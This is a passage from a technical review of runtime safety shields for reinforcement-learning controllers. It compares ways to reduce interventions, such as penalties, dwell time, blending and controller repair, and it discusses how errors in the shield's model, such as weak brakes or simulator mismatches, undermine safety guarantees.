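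Every intervention in the table is necessary, because this network would crash from each of those states if left alone, but the number of interventions ranges from one to four. The patient shields allow the network two seconds of harmless acceleration, so the closing speed builds up to 6 m/s and they then have to remove it step by step. Choosing the smallest correction each time leads to more interventions, because at 4 metres that correction only holds the speed and leaves the car in a state where the network errs again. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues use this nearest-action rule, but they note that it has no long-run guarantee and that how best to choose a replacement is still an open problem.

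Braking immediately is useful only if the shield can predict what the network will do next. A shield designed for every possible network cannot predict this, and if the network would have braked by itself, the early override would be unnecessary.

#### Pricing interference

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, include the controller in the shield's model by estimating how likely each of its next commands is. They then assign a cost to interference and compute the shield that minimises the long-run average of

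γ · c₁ + (1 − γ) · c₂

where c₁ measures how badly the system is performing, c₂ is the cost of changing the controller's command, and γ sets the balance between them.

How the engineer penalizes corrections affects how shields compare. If the network always accelerates at 2 m/s², a shield can hold the speed at every step or brake at half of them. With a fixed penalty per intervention, braking incurs half the total penalty. With a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, the two are equal, because the car's acceleration must average zero to keep a steady distance, so either shield's corrections must average 2 m/s² per step. A long-run average also ignores any finite number of corrections, so it would not distinguish between the one, three and four interventions in the table. It is useful mainly for networks that never stop making mistakes.

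In their main experiment, Pranger and colleagues shielded a traffic light that gave each direction 20 seconds of green in turn. They tested three shields, each penalised for the difference between the longest queues in the two directions and for every override. The override penalty was 5, 7 or 9. After 500 seconds, most of the traffic shifted to one road, and the unshielded light caused long queues. All three shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. Shields with a higher override penalty took longer to start intervening, but all three eventually intervened at the same rate. The delay occurred because the model at first counted at most three waiting cars per road. The queues in the model could therefore differ by at most three, so an override with a penalty of 9 was hard to justify until the model had been updated to include longer queues.

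Earlier quantitative shields treated the controller as an opponent that might issue any command. With up to nine cars per queue in the model, computing such a shield took 632 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for the version that predicts the controller's commands. The two shields performed equally well.

These shields may also override a harmless command because another one is better. In one experiment the shield gave buses priority, which shortened their waiting times at the expense of other traffic. Penalties alone cannot guarantee safety. A shield that assigns a finite penalty to a crash will allow one if that avoids enough interference, just as a network may crash despite the penalty in its reward. The safety proof still holds if the shield first excludes every action that fails the safety test and uses penalties only to choose among the rest. The penalties can then reduce even the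 number of necessary interventions, but the shield may add needless ones if it wrongly predicts what the network will do.

### Keeping the backup in control for longer

If the network errs again as soon as it regains control, the shield can wait before handing control back. The simplest way is to impose a dwell time, a minimum time between switches, as is done to prevent chattering. But a dwell time can delay a switch that is needed, so *Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions* (2025), which concerns controllers that each cover part of a system's range, blocks only the return to the previous region. Similarly, a shield should delay only the return to the network, because the backup must be able to take over at any moment. The safety proof still holds, since the backup can safely stay in control indefinitely.

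*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) calculates how long to wait. Suppose a controller may first let a deviation grow by a factor of up to κ, and shrinks it by a factor ρ at each step. Any dwell time τ with

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

ensures that the deviation has become smaller by the next switch. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.95, that takes 22 steps. The result guarantees that the state stays bounded under any sequence of switches, but a bounded state can still be unsafe: a gap of zero metres is bounded too. It also requires every controller to be stable on its own, which nobody has proved for the network.

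A dwell time can add many needless interventions. In the four-car platoon of Zhu and colleagues, where one correction was probably enough each time, holding the backup for 20 steps would turn the 8 interventions into 160. In the eight-car platoon, where corrections came one after another, a dwell time would add fewer. It might reduce the total if the network makes its mistakes only near the edge and the backup has time to move the cars well away from it. No one has tested this on either platoon.

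Hysteresis replaces the fixed time with a margin. The backup takes over at the edge of the certified set, and the network regains control only once the system is some distance inside. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves for switching systems in general that such a margin enforces a minimum time between switches, because the state needs time to cross it.

The shield has to measure the margin with a quantity that the backup improves. The certificate's value E does not work in the two-car model, because braking leaves it unchanged. If the shield waited for E to fall to −10, the network would never regain control. The gap between the cars would be a better measure, since it grows once they are moving apart. A shield like Zhu and colleagues' may therefore need a second function to measure the margin.

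### Blending the two actions

Instead of switching, a shield can mix the two actions. Cao and colleagues execute

(1 − β) · network's action + β · backup's action

β = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (eᵖ − 1)

where m is the safety margin, 1 well inside the certified set and 0 at its edge. The weight β therefore rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge, where the backup has full control. The sharpness p, between 1 and 25, determines how early this happens. Halfway to the edge, the backup's weight is 38% with p = 1 and practically zero with p = 25. At a margin of 0.1, the weights are 85% and 8%.

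Blending removes abrupt switching but does not reduce the number of interventions. The executed action differs slightly from the network's in almost every state, so the intervention rate is close to 100%. The average weight given to the backup is a more useful measure.

Cao and colleagues compared blending with hard switching on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a target. They also varied how far inside the certified set the backup took full control, from 0 (at the edge) to 1 (always). The table gives average rewards and total violations during training.

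| Distance inside the edge | Reward, blending | Violations, blending | Reward, switching | Violations, switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 498.0 | 1.0 | 142.9 | 53.6 |
| 0.25 | 564.0 | 0.2 | 13.9 | 30.4 |
| 0.5 | 740.8 | 0 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.75 | 693.8 | 0 | 22.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0 | 11.2 | 0 |

Blending did far better in both respects, but the network learned together with the blend, which also adjusted p. The experiment therefore does not show how blending would affect a network already trained without it.

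The few violations at small distances show that the backup's safety proof does not automatically cover blended actions. The monitor in these experiments measures the current state's margin, so a blended action can carry the system across the edge within one step, before the backup has full control. Checking the predicted next state, as Zhu and colleagues' shield does, would make the proof apply again when the model is correct.

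Mixing two good actions can also produce a bad one. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, their average leads into the obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* gives this kind of cancellation as one reason blended controllers are hard to certify. It adds that a weighting that is provably safe everywhere may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary, which would reintroduce the needless corrections that blending was meant to soften.

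## Training or repairing the controller so that it needs fewer corrections

When the network itself causes the corrections, an engineer can train it with the shield in place or repair it after training. Training with the shield can produce a network that works only while something corrects it.

### What the learner stores after an override

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the network using a record of each step, which contains the state, the action, the reward and often the next state. When the shield overrides the network, the record could contain either the action the network proposed or the one the machine executed.

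In the earlier example, a car is 2 metres behind another at the same speed, and its network proposes to accelerate. The shield holds the speed instead, so the gap stays at 2 metres. If the reward is minus the gap in metres, the car receives −2.

| Stored after the override | What the learner can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| "Accelerate", reward −2 | Accelerating here is as good as holding the speed |
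| "Hold", reward −2 | Holding the speed gives −2; nothing about accelerating |
| "Accelerate", reward −2 minus a penalty | Accelerating here is worse than holding the speed |
| "Hold" with its real result, and "accelerate" with a simulated one | Holding the speed is safe, and accelerating leads to a crash |

Crediting the proposed action therefore misleads the learner about the car, since accelerating gets the credit for what holding the speed achieved. Könighofer and colleagues recommend attaching the reward to the action the shield chose. However, if the shield counts as part of the environment, the record that credits the proposed action is accurate until someone removes the shield, because proposing to accelerate does leave the shielded car 2 metres behind.

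Storing the executed action can also cause a problem, depending on the algorithm. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy, which means it can learn from actions that another controller chose, so the shield's actions are valid data. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but its calculation assumes that the current network chose them, which is false for the shield's actions.

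Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested SAC and PPO on a pendulum that had to stay within about 57° of upright. When SAC stored the executed action, the return was 985 out of a possible 1,000, with or without the shield. When PPO did so, the return was 851 with the shield and 307 without it, and the shield intervened in an average of 28 of 200 steps. The other PPO networks scored about 988 and needed no interventions. Storing the executed action prevented PPO from improving in almost all of their experiments. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that interventions near the safety limit kept the network from exploring alternatives, but the broken assumption may also have contributed.

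The last option in the table uses a model to simulate the blocked action, so the learner sees the simulated result without putting the machine at risk. Many shields already have such a model. Hamilton and colleagues describe this option but left testing it for later.

### Penalties for interventions

The usual remedy is to store the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. In principle, with any positive penalty, however small, the best policy never triggers the shield, provided that the shield accepts its own replacement actions. This is because the network could always propose the replacement itself and reach the same next state without the penalty.

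In practice the size of the penalty matters, because training is finite and the network's choices are partly random while it learns. If the penalty is too small, other differences in reward may hide it. If it is very large, the network may learn to stay far from any state where a random action could trigger the shield, even when the best route passes close to such a state.

Hamilton and colleagues tested penalties on a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that dropped as it approached. The table shows results for PPO in two dimensions, with a shield that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set. Each row averages ten networks, each tested 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

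| How the network was trained | Docked, shield on | Steps corrected | Docked, shield off | Steps in violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 0.14% | 68% | 0.15% |
| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 69% | 83% | 67% |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 88% | 0.15% | 89% | 0.18% |
| Shield, executed action stored | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

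The penalty cut the intervention rate from 69% to 0.15% without reducing docking success. A penalty for violations worked just as well without any shield in training, though those networks docked less often. In this task, therefore, a reward that reflected safety made the network safe, and the shield alone did not.

The size of the penalty is less clear. The paper gives it as 0.001 per intervention, but the published returns imply a loss of about 0.1 for each corrected step, perhaps because the spacecraft was also slightly over the speed limit at those moments. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty.

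### Testing for dependence

A controller depends on its shield if it becomes unsafe when the shield is removed. To test for this, an experimenter freezes the trained network, runs it with and without the shield from the same kind of starting states, and compares the results. Hamilton and colleagues looked for a large drop in return and in successful runs.

They found that networks sometimes come to depend on the shield. With PPO and a shield that simulates its backup controller at every step, the pendulum networks did equally well with or without the shield. In two-dimensional docking, networks trained without a penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with the shield but only 34% without it. For networks trained with a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, networks trained with a penalty showed no dependence, succeeding in 89% of runs with the shield and 92% without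 it. Results also varied widely among networks that differed only in their random training seed.

To test whether a controller is safe without its shield, an experimenter should count safety violations as well as completed tasks. In the table above, the networks trained with a shield and no penalty docked about equally often with the shield on and off, so they did not need the shield to complete the task. But with the shield off, they broke a safety limit in 67% of steps.

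In the same table, networks trained with neither a shield nor a penalty also broke the limits in about half of their steps. Training with a shield may not have caused the unsafe behavior, since nothing in the reward discouraged speeding in either case. A test of whether it did needs a control group of networks trained without a shield.

Dependence cannot explain the repeated corrections in Zhu and colleagues' eight-car platoon, because that network never experienced an override during training.

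### Which shields help learning

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks and compared four kinds of shield. Explicit shields look up a safe set computed in advance, while implicit ones simulate the backup controller. Either type can switch fully to the backup or make the smallest safe correction.

Explicit shields that switch to the backup worked best overall. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because these shields let the network explore freely until the last moment. Shields that make small corrections act earlier near a limit, which makes the training data more repetitive. In docking, networks trained with these correcting shields started to succeed sooner but took longer to reach a high return. Implicit shields gave less consistent results. One that made small corrections prevented any improvement in three-dimensional docking but did much better in two dimensions.

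The study also concludes that on-policy algorithms gain more from a shield than off-policy ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because the docking rewards were chosen with PPO in mind. In the two-dimensional task with an explicit switching shield, SAC docked in fewer than 6% of runs however it was trained, so that comparison shows little about how much a shield helps an algorithm that can learn the task.

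Hamilton and colleagues were wary of earlier claims that shields improve learning. They reran published comparisons and found that some had given the shielded networks easier starting states or tuned only the safe method's settings. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for such differences. In Bloem and colleagues' platooning experiments, too, networks earned more reward when the shield was added only after training.

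### A task where training with a shield helped

The more recent *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit. It trained networks to choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save communication and computing, but the machine cannot react during them. Before each action, the shield predicts whether the machine would tilt too far. If so, it substitutes a linear backup controller's action and the shortest permitted wait.

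They compared this with training without the override or its penalty, and with a third method that penalised unsafe predictions but let the action go ahead. The table gives the average wait for the best saved version of each network, averaged over three training runs.

| System | Shield and penalty | Neither | Penalty only | Decisions overridden by the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s | 0.37% |
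| CartPole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s | 0.04% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s | 1.96% |

Training with the shield, which combined an override with a penalty, made the waits 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as training with neither. Training with the penalty alone made the waits shorter than training with neither on two of the three systems, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the override. The comparison is inexact because the penalty-only method adjusted its penalty during training, while the shielded method always subtracted 100. Haroon and colleagues argue that the override lets a network try long waits without having to guard against a crash. With only a penalty, the quadrotor tilted beyond the limit in 35% of time steps.

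The result is consistent with the findings on dependence, because a network can learn better with a shield and still not need it afterwards. Haroon and colleagues trained networks without the shield, whereas the dependence test removes it after training. Their SAC networks never triggered the shield in the main tests, so removing it would have changed nothing in those runs.

The benefit was also smaller on a harder system, a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The average wait was 0.302 seconds with the shield in training and 0.310 seconds without it, though the shield roughly halved how far the craft tilted. A penalty alone achieved the same waits, with no violations.

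The two studies reached different conclusions about algorithms. In Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, PPO either fell back to the shortest wait or kept triggering the shield, and its best average wait was about 0.09 seconds. Haroon and colleagues suggest that large, rare penalties suit off-policy algorithms better because these algorithms can store the penalized events and learn from them repeatedly. Their penalty of 100 was far larger than any reward the network could earn in one step, while Hamilton and colleagues used a penalty of 1 in their pendulum task, against a reward of up to 5. Differences between the tasks could also explain the different conclusions.

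Training cannot remove corrections if the network is unable to choose the action it needs. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's wait at 0.40 seconds and let the network choose only the push, the shield intervened in 80.6% of decisions. A network that could also choose the wait averaged nearly the same time, 0.396 seconds, but needed almost no interventions because it could react quickly when necessary.

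### Whether a shield costs reward

Könighofer and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy keeps that guarantee under a shield, as long as the shield's rules do not change during training. The machine and the shield then behave like a single environment. But the algorithm finds the best policy for that shielded environment, which may be worse than the best policy without a shield. Algorithms that train neural networks usually aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, even without a shield.

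How much reward a controller loses under a shield depends on which safe behavior the shield blocks. The most permissive shield still allows the best safe policy, so any loss comes from the safety rule itself. A shield with a smaller certified set can reduce reward further. In the two-car model with gaps in whole metres, a car can safely follow 1 metre behind another at equal speeds. If the shield adds a margin of 3 metres, the car has to stay at least 4 metres behind, however well its controller is trained.

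Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated delivery drone that wind could push into buildings. Their shields limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. The 0% shield forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. With the other two, the drone flew between the buildings, learned faster and ended with more reward than without a shield. These were pre-shields, so it was always clear which action to credit for the reward.

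### Repairing around a new obstacle

A controller that was safe when installed may need constant correction after its surroundings change. If a new obstacle blocks a route in a mine, for example, a shield has to steer the vehicle around it on every trip. Retraining the controller with the obstacle in place could fix this, but proving the new controller safe can take hours. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the controller and its proof only near the obstacle.

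Their method draws a box around the obstacle, leaves everything outside it unchanged, and tries three kinds of repair inside it:

1. Keep an existing controller and adjust only the last layer of its barrier certificate, which is itself a neural network.
2. If that fails, adjust the controller as well.
3. If that also fails, train a new controller and certificate for the box.

The first repair is fast because the certificate's last layer is a weighted sum, B(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) stands for the outputs of the earlier layers in state x. With φ and the controller fixed, the usual three conditions for a barrier certificate are linear in the weights w. The states in which the system can enter the box take the place of the initial states, and the third condition becomes

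w · (φ(x′) − λφ(x)) ≤ 0

for each step from x to x′ that starts in the box outside the obstacle, with λ between 0 and 1.

A standard solver searches for weights that meet these conditions at every point of a grid, with a margin that covers the states between the points. If none exist, it finds the weights with the smallest total violation. The second repair then adjusts the controller to reduce that violation to zero. Finally, the method checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system enters or leaves the box, because otherwise the system could enter the box in a state that the new certificate doesn't cover.

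Lv and colleagues added five obstacles one after another to each of four small systems, and their method found a proof every time. The first obstacle always required a change to the controller and took between 50 and 932 seconds. Most later obstacles needed only a new last layer, because the method could start from the previous repair. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded within the two-hour limit in only three of the twenty cases, and in those three it took 17.3 times as long on average. Every repair failed when the box was too small, and the faster repairs often failed when it was too large.

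#### Repair compared with repeated intervention

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with the planning shield of Banerjee and colleagues over 200 runs. The repaired controllers succeeded in every run.

| System | New obstacles | Repair time | Shield time | Interventions | Shielded runs that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | 1 | 67.9 s | 269.8 s | 622 | 100% |
| B1 | 3 | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 1,354 | 97% |
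| B2 | 1 | 50.1 s | 102.0 s | 241 | 100% |
| B2 | 3 | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | 389 | 99% |
| Mountain car | 1 | 321.6 s | 587.6 s | 1,265 | 100% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 379.3 s | 1,010.0 s | 2,360 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 1 | 932.3 s | 1,403.0 s | 2,428 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1,101.5 s | 1,841.0 s | 5,789 | 100% |

Repair takes time once, while the shield adds time to every run. For B1 with three obstacles, where the shield succeeded least often, the shield's total added time would match the repair time after about 33 runs. For the pendulum with three obstacles, it would take about 120 runs. If the obstacles disappear before then, the shield takes less time overall.

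These figures also depend on the choice of shield. The shield's total time works out at 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per intervention, probably because it runs a planner to choose replacements. Zhu and colleagues' polynomial shields typically added only about 5% to the running time. Compared with a shield that adds so little, repair might save little or no time, but it could still be worthwhile because the repaired controllers drove better, earning more reward in every comparison. Lv and colleagues say that their results do not show repair to be better in general.

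Some shielded runs failed, which is surprising because a correct shield should prevent every violation. The 97% corresponds to six failures in 200 runs and the 99% to two. Two failures against none could easily be chance, but six against none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Lv and colleagues neither explain the failures nor define success. If success includes reaching a goal, a run in which the shield stops the machine in front of an obstacle would count as a failure even without a crash. If the failures were collisions, the shield's guarantee may not have applied in those runs, because it requires a starting state from which the backup controller can avoid the new obstacle.

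Six collisions could explain why the average reward fell further with the shield than with repair, but so could detours or unfinished runs. When the third obstacle was added to B1, the average fell by 2.7 with the shield and by 0.8 with repair, a difference of 1.9. Elsewhere in the paper, the penalty for a collision is 50 points, so six collisions would lower the average over 200 runs by 1.5. Someone with the logs of the six runs could check whether the system hit anything and whether the shield had a safe plan at the start.

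The pendulum's first repair took more than 15 minutes, during which the old controller had no proof of safety near the obstacle. A vehicle that cannot stop and wait would still need a shield until the repair is finished.

### Changing an action several steps before the crash

Changing only the last action before a violation often doesn't prevent it. Suppose a network always holds its speed, and its car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 6 m/s. The gap shrinks to 14, 8 and 2 metres, then the cars collide. Braking at 14 metres would prevent the collision, but braking at 8 or 2 metres would not, so the repair has to change an action two steps before the last one.

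Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, find such actions automatically. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each:

1. Compute all the states that the system could reach, step by step, until some of them lead to a violation.
2. Look for other actions that would avoid the violation from there. If there are none, go back one step and look for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
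3. Choose one action for each affected cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, while staying close to the original controller.
4. Resume the calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The third step is necessary because two repairs may need different actions in the same cell. The search resembles a safety game but covers only states that the controller might reach. Any repaired controller that the method returns is proved safe in the model, either for a fixed number of steps or forever. The method always finishes, but it may not find a repair.

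Kresse and colleagues tested it on a car following another at constant speed, much like the two-car model. All five controllers could cause collisions, and the method made all five provably safe forever. The repair took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in 12.6% of cells, mostly near the edge of the recoverable states. The method had not been given that edge. When it was, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of cells. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining the same controllers on examples of their failures also led to a proof of safety, but it changed 97% of cells and required the edge in advance. Another retraining method, which was given only the rule that the cars must not touch, did not make any controller completely safe in tests.

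In a docking task, the method proved three controllers safe in 15 to 65 minutes each. One had failed in about a quarter of its test runs and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another had never failed a test but still needed five changes. For a simulated car in a navigation task, the original controller had no violations in 1,000 runs, yet the proof failed until the method changed 39 cells. Those changes may have removed rare dangers that did not show up in the tests, or they may have been necessary only because the method overestimates the set of states the car can reach.

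This kind of repair resembles a shield with its interventions computed in advance. Kresse and colleagues keep the original controller and add a small circuit that corrects its output in the listed cells. The circuit still overrides the original controller, but the machine no longer has to predict or simulate anything to make the corrections. Knowing which states the system can reach keeps the list short. In the docking task, correcting every cell from which a step could lead to danger would have required a circuit at least 18 times as large.

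Neither repair method has been tested on a platoon. Both become much slower as the number of state variables grows, so the eight-car platoon's sixteen variables would probably be too many to handle at once. Each follower in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon observes only three variables, so repairing the followers' controllers separately would be easier.

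## What happens when the shield's model is wrong

Every proof so far, whether for a shield or a repaired controller, is about a model, and the real machine may behave differently. An error in the model can make the shield accept an action that leads to a crash or block one that is harmless. Both mistakes are easy to overlook because a test that runs on the same model has the same error.

### What the guarantee assumes

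A shield's guarantee rests on five assumptions:

1. The model correctly predicts what each action does.
2. Disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.
3. The sensors report the true state.
4. The shield gets to decide as often as the model supposes.
5. The run starts inside the certified set.

The table shows what happens in the two-car model when each of the first four fails in turn. The rear car closes on the front car at 10 m/s. The shield assumes the rear car can brake at 2 m/s² and makes a decision once a second.

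| Assumption | What goes wrong | Gap the shield requires | Gap the car needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | The brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s² | 25 m | 33 m |
| Disturbances | The front car brakes from 10 m/s to a standstill | 25 m | 75 m |
| Sensing | The true closing speed is 11 m/s | 25 m | 30 m |
| Timing | The car accelerates for two seconds before the next decision | 47 m | 73 m |

If the run starts at a gap of 20 metres, the fifth assumption fails. The shield can then only brake, and the cars collide anyway.

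Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, wrote out such assumptions for a car on a single-lane highway and used a theorem prover to show that they rule out collisions on a trip of any length. Their car can always brake at b or harder, while the car in front may brake as hard as B. A run behind another car must start with

gap > L + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

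where L is the length of a car, v the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The gap is the distance between the same point on each car, so it has to exceed L. If both cars drive at 20 m/s with identical brakes of known strength, the other two terms cancel. If the rear car can count on only 2 m/s² and the front car might manage 4, they add 50 metres. A mistake about the other car's brakes can therefore matter as much as one about the car's own.

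The proof also requires the controller to run at least every T seconds. An acceleration a that lasts until the next decision adds

(1 + a/b) · (vT + aT²/2)

to the required gap. With the closing speed in place of v, this gives the 22 metres by which 47 exceeds 25 in the table. Doubling T raises it to 48.

### Brakes that are weaker than assumed

Suppose that worn brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of 2. At 10 m/s the car now needs 50 metres, but the shield still requires only 25. If the cars are 40 metres apart and the network holds its speed, the shield accepts this because the next gap will be 30 metres. In fact a collision was already unavoidable at 40. The network then brakes as hard as it can:

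| Time | Actual gap and closing speed | Shield's prediction for the next second | Gap required at the predicted speed | Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 30 m, 10 m/s | 21 m, 8 m/s | 16 m | accepts |
| 1 s | 20.5 m, 9 m/s | 12.5 m, 7 m/s | 12.25 m | accepts |
| 2 s | 12 m, 8 m/s | 5 m, 6 m/s | 9 m | intervenes |
| 3 s | 4.5 m, 7 m/s | collision | – | intervenes |

The cars collide during the fourth second, still closing at about 6 m/s. The shield's interventions make no difference because the backup controller does what the network is already doing.

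Smaller errors make the shield unsafe only near the edge of the certified set. If the brakes are 10% weaker than assumed, the car needs 27.8 metres to stop instead of 25, so at this speed the shield is wrong only about distances between those two values. But a platoon controller that earns more reward for smaller gaps spends much of its time in that range.

### When the model and the simulator disagree

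Ferlez and colleagues designed their steering filter for a model in which the car has two wheels, the steering responds instantly, and the filter receives the exact distance and angle to the obstacle. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator with four-wheeled vehicles. A controller that trained with the filter had three collisions during training. The paper lists the length of that training as 6,000 episodes in one place and 60,000 in another. In later tests, a controller that had trained without obstacles hit an obstacle in one of 200 episodes.

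Ferlez and colleagues believe that the difference between the two vehicle models caused these collisions, but they did not test this. The filter was designed to keep the centre of the car 4 metres from the obstacle, and a collision occurs when the centre is about 2.3 metres away. If their explanation is right, the model error used up a margin of about 1.7 metres.

Even with a correct model, the filter would not have kept the car off the kerb, because its specification covered the obstacles but not the edges of the road. Steering away from an obstacle can take the car into the kerb. After 6,000 episodes, the controller that trained with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for one that trained among the same obstacles without the filter.

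#### The highway simulator

Prebet and colleagues found several differences between the written specification of their highway task and its simulator. The strangest was the "brake" action, which lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car sped up. A shield that used this action as its backup could have caused the crash it was meant to prevent. The simulator also gave the car full braking power, which was more than the specification stated, and the cars in front rarely braked hard.

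They trained a new network whose brake action actually braked, but left the other differences in place. It drove flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic. They then made the front car perform emergency stops and limited the network's car to the guaranteed minimum braking. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run started from a state where braking in time would have prevented a collision. Two shields based on the proof prevented every crash and raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47. The shields worked because their model included hard braking, which was rare in the network's training.

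A second network, trained with front cars that often made emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 tests. Formal verification still found thousands of situations in which it chose an unsafe action, and 4,852 of these led to crashes in the normal simulator. In 181 cases the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which is impossible according to the proof. The simulator was wrong in these cases because it moved the cars forward in coarse time steps, and the crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues made the steps finer.

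When a model and a simulator disagree, either could be wrong. Prebet and colleagues trusted their model because the written specification supported it, but they point out that such documentation may not always exist.

#### New shields for changed systems

When Zhu and colleagues changed the pendulum, the cart and the self-driving task, they computed each new shield from the new equations, so no new shield relied on an outdated model. They do not report how the old shields would have performed in the changed systems, which matters when nobody notices the change.

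### Building errors into the model

The simplest precaution is to allow for a limited error in the model. Zhu and colleagues do this by requiring a certificate to hold for every disturbance within set bounds. In the two-car model, an engineer who expects the brakes to deliver between 1.5 and 2 m/s² would require a gap of 33 metres at 10 m/s. If the brakes deliver the full 2 m/s², 25 metres would be enough, and the extra 8 metres will cause needless interventions. Narrower bounds would reduce these interventions but could not cover a large change in the machine.

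The disturbance bounds can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues assume that an engineer can estimate them accurately by fitting a normal distribution to the observed disturbances. But a normal distribution has no upper limit, so some disturbances will exceed any bound taken from it. If the bound is set at three standard deviations, 0.27% of disturbances will exceed it, or about one every four seconds if there are 100 independent disturbances a second. Most of these would do no harm, since the system is rarely at the edge of the certified set, but the proof no longer covers a run in which one occurs.

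#### Learning the model from data

If the result of an action is partly random, the model's probabilities may be wrong too. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples. For each state and action, they count how often each next state follows and compute an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. It uses a function β with β(s) = 1 in unsafe states and, everywhere else,

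β(s) = min over actions, max over the allowed probabilities, of the expected β(s′).

This is a safety game with probabilities in place of wins and losses. β(s) is the lowest risk of a violation that a controller can guarantee from state s. If β in the starting state exceeds the permitted risk, no shield can guarantee that limit.

The intervals matter most for rare events. If a robot's wheels never slip in 100 trials, the best single estimate of the probability of slipping is zero, and a shield built on that estimate treats slipping as impossible. The 95% interval, however, reaches up to 3.6%. If the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and all the intervals must be correct together with 95% confidence, each has to be wider, and this one reaches 10%. With only 20 trials, a robot that slips 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never slipping.

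Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With small to moderate samples, the shields built on single estimates often failed to reach the required probability of safety, though they frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields reached it whenever they could be built, but earned less reward when data were scarce. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples made the intervals too wide to build a robust shield. The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes.

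Sampling cannot prove that an event never happens. The method therefore requires prior knowledge of which transitions are possible, or at least of the minimum probability a possible transition can have. It also needs a lot of data. The two-car game of Brorholt and colleagues has 50,944 states and three actions. Trying every action 1,000 times in every state would take 153 million one-second trials, or almost five years of driving. In practice most of the data would have to come from a simulator, so the intervals would describe the simulator rather than the car.

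A shield can also start with a poor model and improve it during training. In most of the environments tested in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a shield allowed about as many violations as one that knew the true probabilities. The first update usually changed the shield most. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that a shield that looks ahead when choosing among safe actions coped with differences between simulation and reality without retraining, but the experiments were in grid worlds.

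### Limits on the probability of a violation

If some risk is unavoidable, a shield can at best limit it. The limit applies to the average over many runs in the assumed model and doesn't guarantee that any particular run is safe. With a limit of 1% per run, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs can be as high as 63%. When Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a grid with lava under limits of 1% and 0.1%, a few violations still occurred, as such limits allow. If the model underestimates the risk of each action, the true violation rate may exceed the limit.

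Some popular shields do not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* discusses δ-shields, which compare the risk of each action with that of the safest one available. The paper's example has three successive stages, each with a 10% risk of disaster. The controller can avoid the first two risks but not the third, so the lowest possible total is 10%. Suppose the shield accepts any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk. Taking either avoidable risk alone raises the total from 10% to 19%, so the shield accepts each one when it arises. A controller that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%.

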